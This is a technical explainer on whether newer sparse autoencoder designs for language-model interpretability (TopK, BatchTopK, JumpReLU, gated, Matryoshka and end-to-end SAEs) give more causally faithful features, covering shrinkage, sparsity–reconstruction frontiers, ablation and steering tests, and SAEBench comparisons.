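# Do TopK, JumpReLU, gated and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders find more causally faithful features?

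## Sparse autoencoders, the sparsity–reconstruction frontier and causal tests

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few features, drawn from a learned dictionary of thousands. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature, give it a label such as "plural noun" or "words about nursing", and then use the labelled features to explain or change the model's behaviour.

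Since 2024, several newer designs have competed with the original SAE, including TopK, JumpReLU, gated and Matryoshka SAEs. They reconstruct the model's activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Better reconstruction does not establish that the features do in the model what their labels suggest, which has to be tested by removing, swapping or amplifying a feature and observing what changes.

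### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has an *activation*, a vector of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, write the activation after layer $l$ as $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$. The last layer turns its input into a probability for every possible next token. Changing an activation at one layer therefore changes the input to every later layer.

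In a transformer, the standard language model architecture, each layer has an attention block, which carries information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still common in interpretability research, the residual stream has 768 numbers for each token. Researchers train many SAEs on the residual stream and others on the output of a single block.

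Researchers loosely call one number in such a vector a neuron. Reading an activation neuron by neuron works badly because most neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) show a neuron in the small open model Pythia-70M that seems to fire at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on tokens with capital letters or numbers. When they asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable neurons and SAE parts were, from 0 to 100, random neurons averaged 32.6 and random SAE parts 52.8.

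The usual explanation is *superposition*: the model represents more properties than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Let a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$ stand for two properties, where each $f$ is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. A ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, gets both back: $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ gives the first and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ the second. This fails only when both properties are present and cancel out. If each turns up independently on one token in a hundred, that happens on one token in ten thousand. A network can afford this kind of crowding as long as few properties are present at a time. (Neurons can also look mixed for a duller reason. If the model's directions are at right angles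 to each other but rotated against the neuron axes, every neuron responds to several properties with no crowding at all.)

An SAE tries to undo the mixing. In the basic design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe it, an encoder and a decoder work in turn:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,z + b_D$$

The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. Each entry $z_i$ of the result is the value of one *latent*, and most are zero on any given token. The decoder gives each latent its own direction $d_i$ (column $i$ of $W_D$), multiplies that direction by $z_i$, and adds everything up into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The dictionary is much wider than the activation: for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues start with 46,080 latents. Training minimises

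$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, so every active latent adds to the loss. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Training also keeps each decoder direction at length one. Otherwise it could lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking all the values and lengthening the directions to match. The penalty still favors smaller values as well as fewer active latents, so the active latents' values end up too small. Some of the newer designs were first developed to fix this.

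A latent is a unit of the SAE. From here on, a *feature* means a property that the language model itself represents. Researchers hope that latents match features, but no term in the loss requires it.

### How to read a frontier plot

Two numbers summarise an SAE in most papers. The first is L0, the average number of latents active on a token, where lower means sparser. The other measures how good the reconstruction is, and here there are two common choices. *Variance explained* compares the vectors themselves:

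$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

*Loss recovered* compares what happens to the model's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal next-token loss, $H^*$ is the loss when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace $x$. A score of 1 means that the swap does no harm, and 0 means that it is as bad as deleting the activation.

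An SAE can score well on either measure and still raise the model's loss substantially. One of the residual-stream SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained explains 96% of the variance and recovers 94% of the loss, yet inserting its reconstruction raises the model's loss by 0.55. The formula above implies that zeroing the residual stream raised the loss by about 9, so an increase of 0.55 still counts as 94% recovered. An SAE on one attention block explains only 83% of the variance and recovers 95% of the loss, but it raises the loss by only 0.01 because the model performs almost as well without that block. Some researchers use the average activation as the baseline instead of zeros, and Shi and colleagues warn that scores from the two baselines are not comparable.

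Making an SAE sparser tends to worsen its reconstruction, so a single SAE is hard to judge. Researchers therefore train the same design at several values of $\lambda$ (or whatever sets its sparsity), plot reconstruction against L0, and join the points to form the design's *sparsity–reconstruction frontier*. For example, Braun and colleagues compare ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small with "end-to-end" SAEs, which they trained to preserve the model's output distribution instead of the activation.

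| Training | L0 | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 39.7 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 |

End-to-end SAEs have a better frontier than ordinary SAEs. At roughly equal sparsity, around 40 active latents, end-to-end training cuts the damage by more than half. At equal damage, around 0.145, the end-to-end SAE needs 27.5 active latents, compared with 69.4 for the ordinary SAE. These comparisons have to hold sparsity or damage fixed because a design can always improve reconstruction by using more active latents. The differences between designs also depend on the sparsity range. In *SAEBench*, their curves are clearly separated below an L0 of 100, but most run close together between 100 and 500.

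### Ablation, swapping and steering

Loss recovered does involve an intervention, since it swaps the whole activation for its reconstruction. But it tests all the latents together and no latent in particular. Tests of a single latent start from an identity that Marks and colleagues put at the centre of their method:

$$x = \underbrace{\sum_i z_i d_i + b_D}_{\text{decoded latents}} + \underbrace{e(x)}_{\text{error}}$$

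The error term $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$ is simply whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. With it included the equation is exact, so an experimenter can rewrite the activation this way without disturbing the model, and then edit one latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write such interventions as edits added to the original activation, which comes to the same thing. For latent $j$ at one token:

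| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $x - z_j d_j$ |
| Mean ablation, with reference value $r_j$ | $x + (r_j - z_j)\,d_j$ |
| Swap, with the value $z'_j$ from another prompt | $x + (z'_j - z_j)\,d_j$ |
| Steering, with strength $\alpha$ | $x + \alpha\, d_j$ |

In all four, the error term stays unchanged. If the experimenter dropped it and passed on only the edited reconstruction, the output would change even if editing the latent had no effect. With the residual-stream SAE above, the loss would be 0.55 higher before any latent was edited, and comparing an SAE with large errors to one with small errors would mostly measure the errors.

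The formulas also show how an SAE's design can affect each intervention. Ablation and swapping depend on $z_j$, and therefore on the encoder, which determines when a latent fires. Ablating a latent does nothing on inputs where it should fire but doesn't. The best-known example is *absorption*, where a more specific latent fires instead. Steering uses only the decoder direction, so a new activation function can affect a steering result only by changing the directions learned in training.

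*Causal faithfulness* is the degree to which intervening on a latent has the effects that its supposed feature has in the model. It has several parts, and a latent can satisfy some but not others. Suppose a latent is labeled "plural subject", and the model, given the text "The teachers", assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is".

- **Necessity:** removing the latent weakens the preference for "are".
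- **Completeness:** removing the latent, or a small chosen set of latents, removes the whole effect of plurality, with none left in other latents or in the error term.
- **Isolation:** removing it leaves everything else alone, such as the model's grasp that the sentence is about a school.
- **Control:** adding the latent's direction after "The teacher" makes the model prefer "are".

For the agreement example, Marks and colleagues measure the output as $m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$, and the effect of an intervention as the change in $m$. Control is the easiest of the four to achieve. Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few key latents can be enough to change behaviour even when many other latents also carry the concept. Ablation is stricter because it removes the concept's influence only if the experimenter has found every latent that carries it.

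Intervening separately on tens of thousands of latents takes too much compute, so researchers often estimate the effects with *attribution patching*. They compute the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation and take its dot product with the edit, $\Delta x \cdot \nabla_x m$. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all latents combined. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most latents and error terms, but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where they used a slower but more accurate variant.

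### Why a better frontier might help, and why it might not

A better sparsity–reconstruction frontier could make latents more causally faithful because it means a smaller error term $e(x)$ at equal L0. Ablating latents cannot remove an effect that runs through $e(x)$. If the error carries some of the model's information that the subject is plural, no set of latents will be complete. A smaller error leaves less room for the model's computation to happen outside the dictionary.

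*Sparse Feature Circuits* shows that this is a practical problem. Marks and colleagues looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects, treating every latent and every error term as a separate node. They kept the nodes with the largest effects and set the rest to their average values. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Some of those nodes were error terms, which together made up 1–15% of the variance in each activation. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance that any set of latents could reach. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. Ablating only a few latents also destroyed performance on the task, even with every error term left in place. The latents were therefore necessary, but the errors still held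 something that the model needed. The researchers also noticed that the error nodes took a smaller share of the total effect with better SAEs, as the argument predicts, though they report this as an impression and not as a measured result.

Engels and colleagues, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, found that a linear regression on the activation predicted part of the SAE's error vector, with an average $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the SAE. Both the predictable part and the remainder raised the model's loss in proportion to their size.

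One reason for doubt is that the standard loss has no term for anything that happens after the SAE's layer. Squared error weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, and the model may make little use of that variation. In an extreme case in GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, although ablating that direction after the first token hardly changed the output. An SAE with a loss that included the output and the later layers used two. A design could improve on the variance-explained frontier by describing such directions in more detail, even though ablating the extra latents would have no effect.

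Training SAEs on the model's output does not guarantee causally faithful features either. At equal L0, end-to-end SAEs caused less than 45% of the loss increase of ordinary ones, a much better frontier by that measure. But the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on the output alone reproduced later layers' activations badly, so the model was reaching similar predictions through different intermediate activations. To bring these closer to the originals, they had to add the reconstruction error at later layers to the loss. A very good loss-recovered score is therefore compatible with latents that do not play the same causal role in the unmodified model.

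The other main objection is that many different dictionaries reconstruct about equally well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a latent in the other SAE. They found that 42% of latents were shared in Pythia-160M, and only 30% in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 latents. Many of the unshared latents had good explanations. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity, which counts somewhat against the expectation that a better sparsity–reconstruction frontier brings latents closer to the model's own features.

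Later work partly answers this objection. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. By a looser criterion that used only decoder directions, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Because the stable latents fired more often, the researchers masked four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Masking the stable ones still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents spanned much the same subspace in every run, but along different axes. The choice of axes hardly affects a frontier plot, but it matters when intervening on a single latent. If two properties share a plane and the SAE's axes lie at an angle to both, ablating one axis removes some of each property.

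An SAE could be sparse and reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything. Karvonen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1, which could give every activation its own latent. They call the frontier "necessary but not sufficient", which seems about right. A good frontier limits how much of the computation can be left in the reconstruction error, but it doesn't determine how the SAE divides the rest among its latents. Necessity, isolation and control all depend on that division.

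### What the experiments measure

Experiments that compare SAE designs also differ in the outcome they measure. The most direct outcome is the model's output. The experimenter edits a latent, runs the remaining layers, and records how the probabilities or the generated text change. Only this kind of result can show that the model uses a latent. However, strong steering can push an activation to values that ordinary text never produces, and the model's response there may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

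Other experiments measure the accuracy of a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as a person's profession, from the activations. Two of the eight *SAEBench* metrics ablate latents and then test what such a probe can still predict from the SAE's output. These tests take little compute because they use stored activations instead of running the language model again. However, they measure how ablation affects the probe rather than the language model. The model's later layers might ignore the information the probe uses, or get the same information from activations the probe doesn't use.

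Some widely used scores involve no intervention, so they measure when a latent fires but don't test how its firing affects the model. In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of a latent and then uses it to predict which texts will activate the latent. In sparse probing, a classifier has to detect a named concept from only one or a few latents.

Guo and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models, no statistic computed from activations and outputs on observed prompts can in general determine the effect of an intervention. Those prompts vary the activation only along certain directions, so two models could match on every prompt and still respond differently when the activation is changed in another direction. Access to the model's gradients removes the ambiguity. In an example chosen afterwards, Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, gives "Turkish" a probability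 of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a statistical ranking put first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd, a much smaller edit, raised it to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradient estimates correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of the cases where there was one, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe.

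## How the newer designs work and what they gain in reconstruction

The newer designs all keep the linear decoder of the basic SAE and change the encoder, the loss, or both. The encoder first computes one raw score per latent, called its *pre-activation*:

$$\pi = W_E\,x + b_E$$

An activation function then turns these scores into latent values. In the basic design this function is a ReLU, and the L1 penalty that keeps most latents at zero also lowers the values of the active ones. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this reduction in different ways, while Matryoshka SAEs address a separate problem with large dictionaries.

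### Shrinkage

Suppose that an activation contains a feature's direction with strength $a$, that one latent has exactly this direction, and that no other latent overlaps with it. If the latent takes the value $f$, its share of the basic loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Setting the derivative $-2(a - f) + \lambda$ to zero gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 4$, the best value for the latent is 8. The correct value of 10 gives a loss of 40, all from the penalty, while 8 gives a loss of 36, with 4 from reconstruction error and 32 from the penalty. Researchers call this bias toward smaller values *shrinkage*. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a feature of strength 1 and $\lambda = 1$, where the SAE reconstructs only half of the feature.

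Shrinkage makes ablation incomplete. In the example, zero ablation removes 8 units of the feature and leaves 2 in the error term. The remainder has a fixed size, so it matters most when the feature is weak. At $a = 4$, the latent's activation is 2, and ablation removes only half of the feature. An experimenter would then underestimate how much the model relies on the feature.

Shrinkage affects other interventions less. In a swap between two prompts where the latent fires, both values are 2 too low, so the error cancels, but it doesn't cancel if the latent is off in one of them. Steering doesn't use the latent's value, so shrinkage cannot affect it directly.

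In a real SAE the decoder directions overlap, and neighbouring latents may make up some of the missing strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore measure shrinkage on the whole reconstruction, by finding the $\gamma$ for which $\hat{x}/\gamma$ has the smallest squared error. $\gamma$ is 1 for an unbiased SAE and less than 1 for an SAE with shrinkage. In a one-layer language model, ordinary SAEs had $\gamma$ below 1, and it fell further as $\lambda$ increased.

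The new activation functions directly make ablations cleaner only by removing this bias. Any other improvement must come from the directions and firing patterns that an SAE learns.

### Gated SAEs

The encoder of a basic SAE uses one number both to determine whether a latent fires and to estimate how strongly. A gated SAE separates these two steps.

$$\pi_{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_D) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

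$$z = \mathbb{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_D) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The first factor is 1 where the gate is open and 0 where it is closed. The second is the latent's magnitude, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The penalty can now apply to the gate but not to the magnitude.

The difficulty is that the gate is a step function. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent gets no information about how to adjust it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by giving the gate scores a reconstruction task of their own:

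$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}))\|_2^2$$

The first term trains the magnitudes and the decoder. The second pushes the gate scores down, which closes most gates. The third treats the positive gate scores as latent values and measures how well they reconstruct the activation, which keeps a gate open when its latent is useful. This second reconstruction goes through a frozen copy of the decoder, so the penalised scores don't influence the dictionary. The gate scores still shrink, but this does no harm because the SAE uses only their sign.

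To save parameters, the two halves of the encoder share each latent's direction and differ only in scale and bias, with $W_{\text{mag}} = e^{r} W_{\text{gate}}$ for a learned scale $r$ per latent. The gate is then open exactly when the magnitude's pre-activation exceeds

$$\theta = b_{\text{mag}} - e^{r}\, b_{\text{gate}}$$

A gated SAE with shared directions is therefore an SAE with a threshold for each latent, like a JumpReLU SAE, but the two are trained differently.

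The researchers compared gated and ordinary SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, at several layers and on the residual stream, attention and MLP outputs. The extra reconstruction in gated SAEs makes each training step take 50% more compute, so the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. Gated SAEs still had the better trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered at every site. At many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered, and their $\gamma$ was close to 1.

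Most of the gated SAE's improvement comes from different encoder and decoder directions rather than from the end of shrinkage. The conference version of *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment that took a trained ordinary SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to gated SAEs. For ablation, this means that the latents' values can be corrected without a new dictionary. It also means that a gated SAE's better frontier mostly reflects a change in the dictionary, whose causal effects would need to be measured separately.

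The same paper reports a blinded study in which raters, who were authors or colleagues with experience of SAEs, judged 342 latents as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 2, gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). A significance test did not reject the hypothesis that the two kinds of latent are equally interpretable ($p = 0.06$).

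### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_E(x - b_D)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

Without a penalty, no term in the loss favours small values. In the worked example, a latent among the $k$ largest only has to minimise $(a - f)^2$, so its value is 10. Choosing $k$ also fixes L0 in advance, whereas users of L1 have to try several values of $\lambda$ to reach a given sparsity.

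Gradients pass unchanged through the $k$ latents that survive the cut. The others get none, which creates a new problem. A latent that never makes the top $k$ never receives a gradient, so it stays *dead*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss, AuxK:

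$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

Here $e$ is the reconstruction error, and $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of that error from the highest-scoring dead latents, usually 512. This trains the dead latents to represent the part of the activation that the live ones fail to reconstruct. The OpenAI researchers gave this term a small weight, and only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

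To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept each SAE's choice of active latents and its decoder, and searched for the latent values that minimised the squared error. In ReLU SAEs, these values were higher on average than the encoder's. In TopK SAEs, they were not, and they differed less from the encoder's values. Using the best values in ReLU SAEs closed only part of the gap to TopK. The rest comes from a better choice of latents and directions, which agrees with the result from the gated SAEs.

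On GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at equal L0 and about as well as gated SAEs. Its advantage was larger on the language model's own loss, where it beat the other designs even at the same squared error. The 16-million-latent SAE also does substantial damage despite a high loss recovered. It recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zero ablation, but GPT-4 with this SAE inserted predicts text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would.

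TopK latents were also easier to describe with simple token patterns than ReLU latents. Gao and colleagues automatically generated a pattern for each latent and tested it on new text. At similar L0, the share of a latent's activations that its pattern caught was over 1.5 times as large for TopK as for ReLU, with slightly lower precision. The researchers take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious weak activations. The test measures when latents fire and involves no intervention.

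The main weakness of TopK is that it uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, however much or little there is to represent. This could also affect ablation results. A latent fires only if it is among the $k$ highest-scoring on that token, so when a feature is present but its latent ranks just below the cutoff, the latent's activation is zero and ablating it does nothing.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. For a batch of $n$ activations, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations. With the paper's batch size of 4,096 and $k = 32$, that is 131,072 values, and one token may get 80 latents while another gets only one. The loss is otherwise the same as for TopK, including AuxK.

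After training, a latent's value should not depend on which other texts happen to be in the batch. The researchers therefore average the smallest value that survived the cut over many batches,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{z_{i,j} : z_{i,j} > 0\}\big]$$

and use this number as a fixed threshold for every latent. In use, then, a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold, and the other latents on a token no longer affect whether a given latent fires.

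The trained SAEs used the extra freedom, giving some activations a single latent and others more than 80. One cluster at the low end came from the marker that opens every text, whose activation carries little information. At equal average L0, BatchTopK mostly reconstructed better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. It beat JumpReLU on both reconstruction and model loss in GPT-2 small. In Gemma-2-2B it reconstructed better than JumpReLU at every sparsity, but had lower model loss only at $k = 16$. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability but expected it to be similar to TopK's.

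### JumpReLU SAEs

A ReLU has difficulty separating a weak signal from noise. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 10 when its feature is present and anywhere up to 3 when it is absent. A ReLU would let the latent fire on many tokens without the feature. Lowering the bias by 3 stops this, but then the latent reads 7 where it should read 10, which is shrinkage again without any help from the penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use a toy example of this kind to motivate a different activation function:

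$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(\pi) = \pi \, H(\pi - \theta)$$

$H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Scores below the threshold $\theta$ become zero, and scores above it stay as they are. With $\theta = 3$, the latent in the example does not respond to the noise and outputs 10. Each latent learns its own threshold.

The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

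For the isolated feature from before, activating the JumpReLU latent adds a fixed $\lambda$ to the loss and removes $a^2$ of squared error. With $\lambda = 4$, the latent should activate whenever $a$ exceeds 2, and its activation should equal $a$. The ReLU SAE with $\lambda = 4$ also stays inactive up to a strength of 2, but above that its activation is 2 too low. The JumpReLU activation has no such error, so ablating it removes the whole feature. Neither design lets an experimenter ablate a feature that is too weak to activate its latent.

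This loss gives the thresholds no gradient. A tiny change in $\theta$ almost never changes which latents fire in a given batch, so the loss stays flat and then jumps. Averaged over all the data, however, the loss changes smoothly, because raising a threshold slightly turns off a small share of firings. The researchers derive the gradient of this average:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

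The last factor is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which determines how many firings a small change in the threshold would affect. The expectation is how much those borderline firings improve the reconstruction on average, and $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty for each firing. Training lowers the threshold when the average improvement exceeds $\lambda$ and raises it when the improvement is smaller.

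In practice the training code estimates this gradient with a *straight-through estimator*. The forward pass uses the true step function. The backward pass replaces its derivative with a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold:

$$\frac{\partial H(\pi - \theta)}{\partial \theta} \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, K\!\left(\frac{\pi - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $K$ is 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and 0 elsewhere. Only pre-activations inside the window influence the threshold through this term. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, for activations scaled so that their squared length averages 1. A wider window gives a more biased estimate, and a narrower one a noisier estimate. The sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds. All other parameters learn purely to reconstruct, so they have no incentive to keep values small.

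The researchers trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, using the outputs of three layers and of those layers' attention and MLP blocks. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs raised the model's loss as little as TopK SAEs or slightly less, and consistently less than gated SAEs. The researchers call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods, partly because it is more efficient to train.

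Five people rated the interpretability of 405 latents from 81 SAEs without knowing which design each came from, and gave all three designs similar ratings. In an automated interpretability test with Google's Gemini Flash, JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher than gated ones on average, but scores varied far more within each design than between the two.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, but 0.06% of 131,000 is 79 latents, which would supply about 8 or more of the active latents on an average token. All these SAEs had an L0 under 100, so in an SAE near that limit, these latents would make up a noticeable share of the active ones. *Jumping Ahead* also raises the possibility that they partly explain the better reconstruction, and that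 penalizing them would push JumpReLU back towards the gated frontier.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs change what groups of latents have to do, whereas the designs so far change how latents fire. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem that gets worse as dictionaries grow. An SAE activates fewer latents when it replaces a general latent with specific ones, so a "punctuation" latent can split into one for commas, one for full stops and one for question marks. An SAE can also merge independent properties such as "red" and "triangle" into a single "red triangle" latent, and ablating that latent would remove both properties at once.

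A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and asks several nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| x - (W_{D,\,1:m}\, z_{1:m} + b_D) \big\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The subscript $1{:}m$ means that only the first $m$ latents are used. The Gemma-2-2B autoencoder was trained with five sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents appear in all five terms, so they have to be useful without the rest, which favours general properties. The last 34,816 appear only in the final term and can specialise. This also encourages a general latent to keep firing where a more specific one exists, because the smaller portions may not include the specific one.

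The nested loss works with different activation functions. The Gemma-2-2B experiments used BatchTopK, so gradients pass through the cut as before, and no L1 penalty shrinks the activations. Training took about 50% longer than for a comparable standard SAE.

The nested loss makes reconstruction slightly worse, as expected from an extra constraint. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance and the BatchTopK SAE 72%. The difference in the language model's own loss largely disappeared at higher L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka latents may capture the model's internal representations better even though they reproduce the raw activations less exactly. That is possible, but a more modest explanation is that the missing 2% of variance lies in directions that later layers hardly use, like the high-variance direction that Braun and colleagues found in GPT-2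 small. Replacing the whole activation with its reconstruction cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

In an automated interpretability test on 1,000 latents, Matryoshka latents scored about as well as BatchTopK latents and better than latents from several other designs.

### The SAEBench suite

Each of these comparisons comes from the researchers who introduced the design, using their own models, data and training settings. *SAEBench* offers a more even-handed comparison, because Karvonen and colleagues trained all of its 200-plus SAEs, covering seven designs, with the same software library. They trained them on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Bussmann and colleagues trained their Matryoshka SAEs to match this suite, with the same data in the same order.

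The seventh design, p-anneal, comes from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). It keeps the ReLU but gradually shifts the penalty from the L1 norm towards a count of active latents during training.

The table gives the ranking by loss recovered below an L0 of 100, for the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B.

| Rank | Design | A latent fires when its score is | What sets the sparsity |
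|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BatchTopK | above one shared threshold (after training) | chosen average $k$ |
| 2 | TopK | among the $k$ largest on the token | chosen $k$ |
| 3 | JumpReLU | above the latent's own threshold | penalty on the number of active latents |
| 4 | Gated | above a threshold set by the gate | L1 penalty on gate scores |
| 5 | Matryoshka | as for BatchTopK | chosen average $k$ |
| 6 | p-anneal | positive | penalty moving from L1 towards L0 |
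| 7 | ReLU | positive | L1 penalty on latent values |

The bottom two are the only designs that penalise the values of the latents they use. They also still reconstruct less accurately than the other five at an L0 between 100 and 500, where those five perform about equally well. Reconstruction trends were similar on Pythia-160M.

The ranking among the top four designs is less certain. JumpReLU is behind TopK in *SAEBench*, but it matched or beat TopK on Gemma 2 9B in *Jumping Ahead*. The two studies differ in model, dictionary size and, above all, training length. *SAEBench* used 500 million tokens and *Jumping Ahead* used 8 billion. JumpReLU may need more data than TopK to converge, because only scores very close to a threshold can change that threshold, but neither study tests this. Differences between the top four designs therefore partly reflect the *training recipe*, meaning everything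 about an SAE's training apart from its activation function. The gap between these designs and the ReLU SAE is more robust, because it appears in every comparison above that includes a ReLU SAE.

The reconstruction ranking also predicts *SAEBench*'s other scores poorly. Matryoshka SAEs rank fifth on reconstruction but first on several scores that involve ablating or swapping latents.

### Training on the model's output

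All the losses above measure error in the activation itself. The end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues measure it at the end of the language model instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\, p(\hat{x})\big) + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Here $p(x)$ is the model's next-token distribution with the original activation, and $p(\hat{x})$ is its distribution with the reconstruction in its place. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are. Each training step takes much more compute because gradients must pass back through all the later layers of the language model. The encoder can still be an ordinary ReLU, since the method changes the training target rather than the activation function.

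Unlike TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which improve on the frontier by describing the activation more accurately, end-to-end SAEs improve on it because they can leave out whatever the output doesn't depend on. This should remove latents that have no effect on the output.

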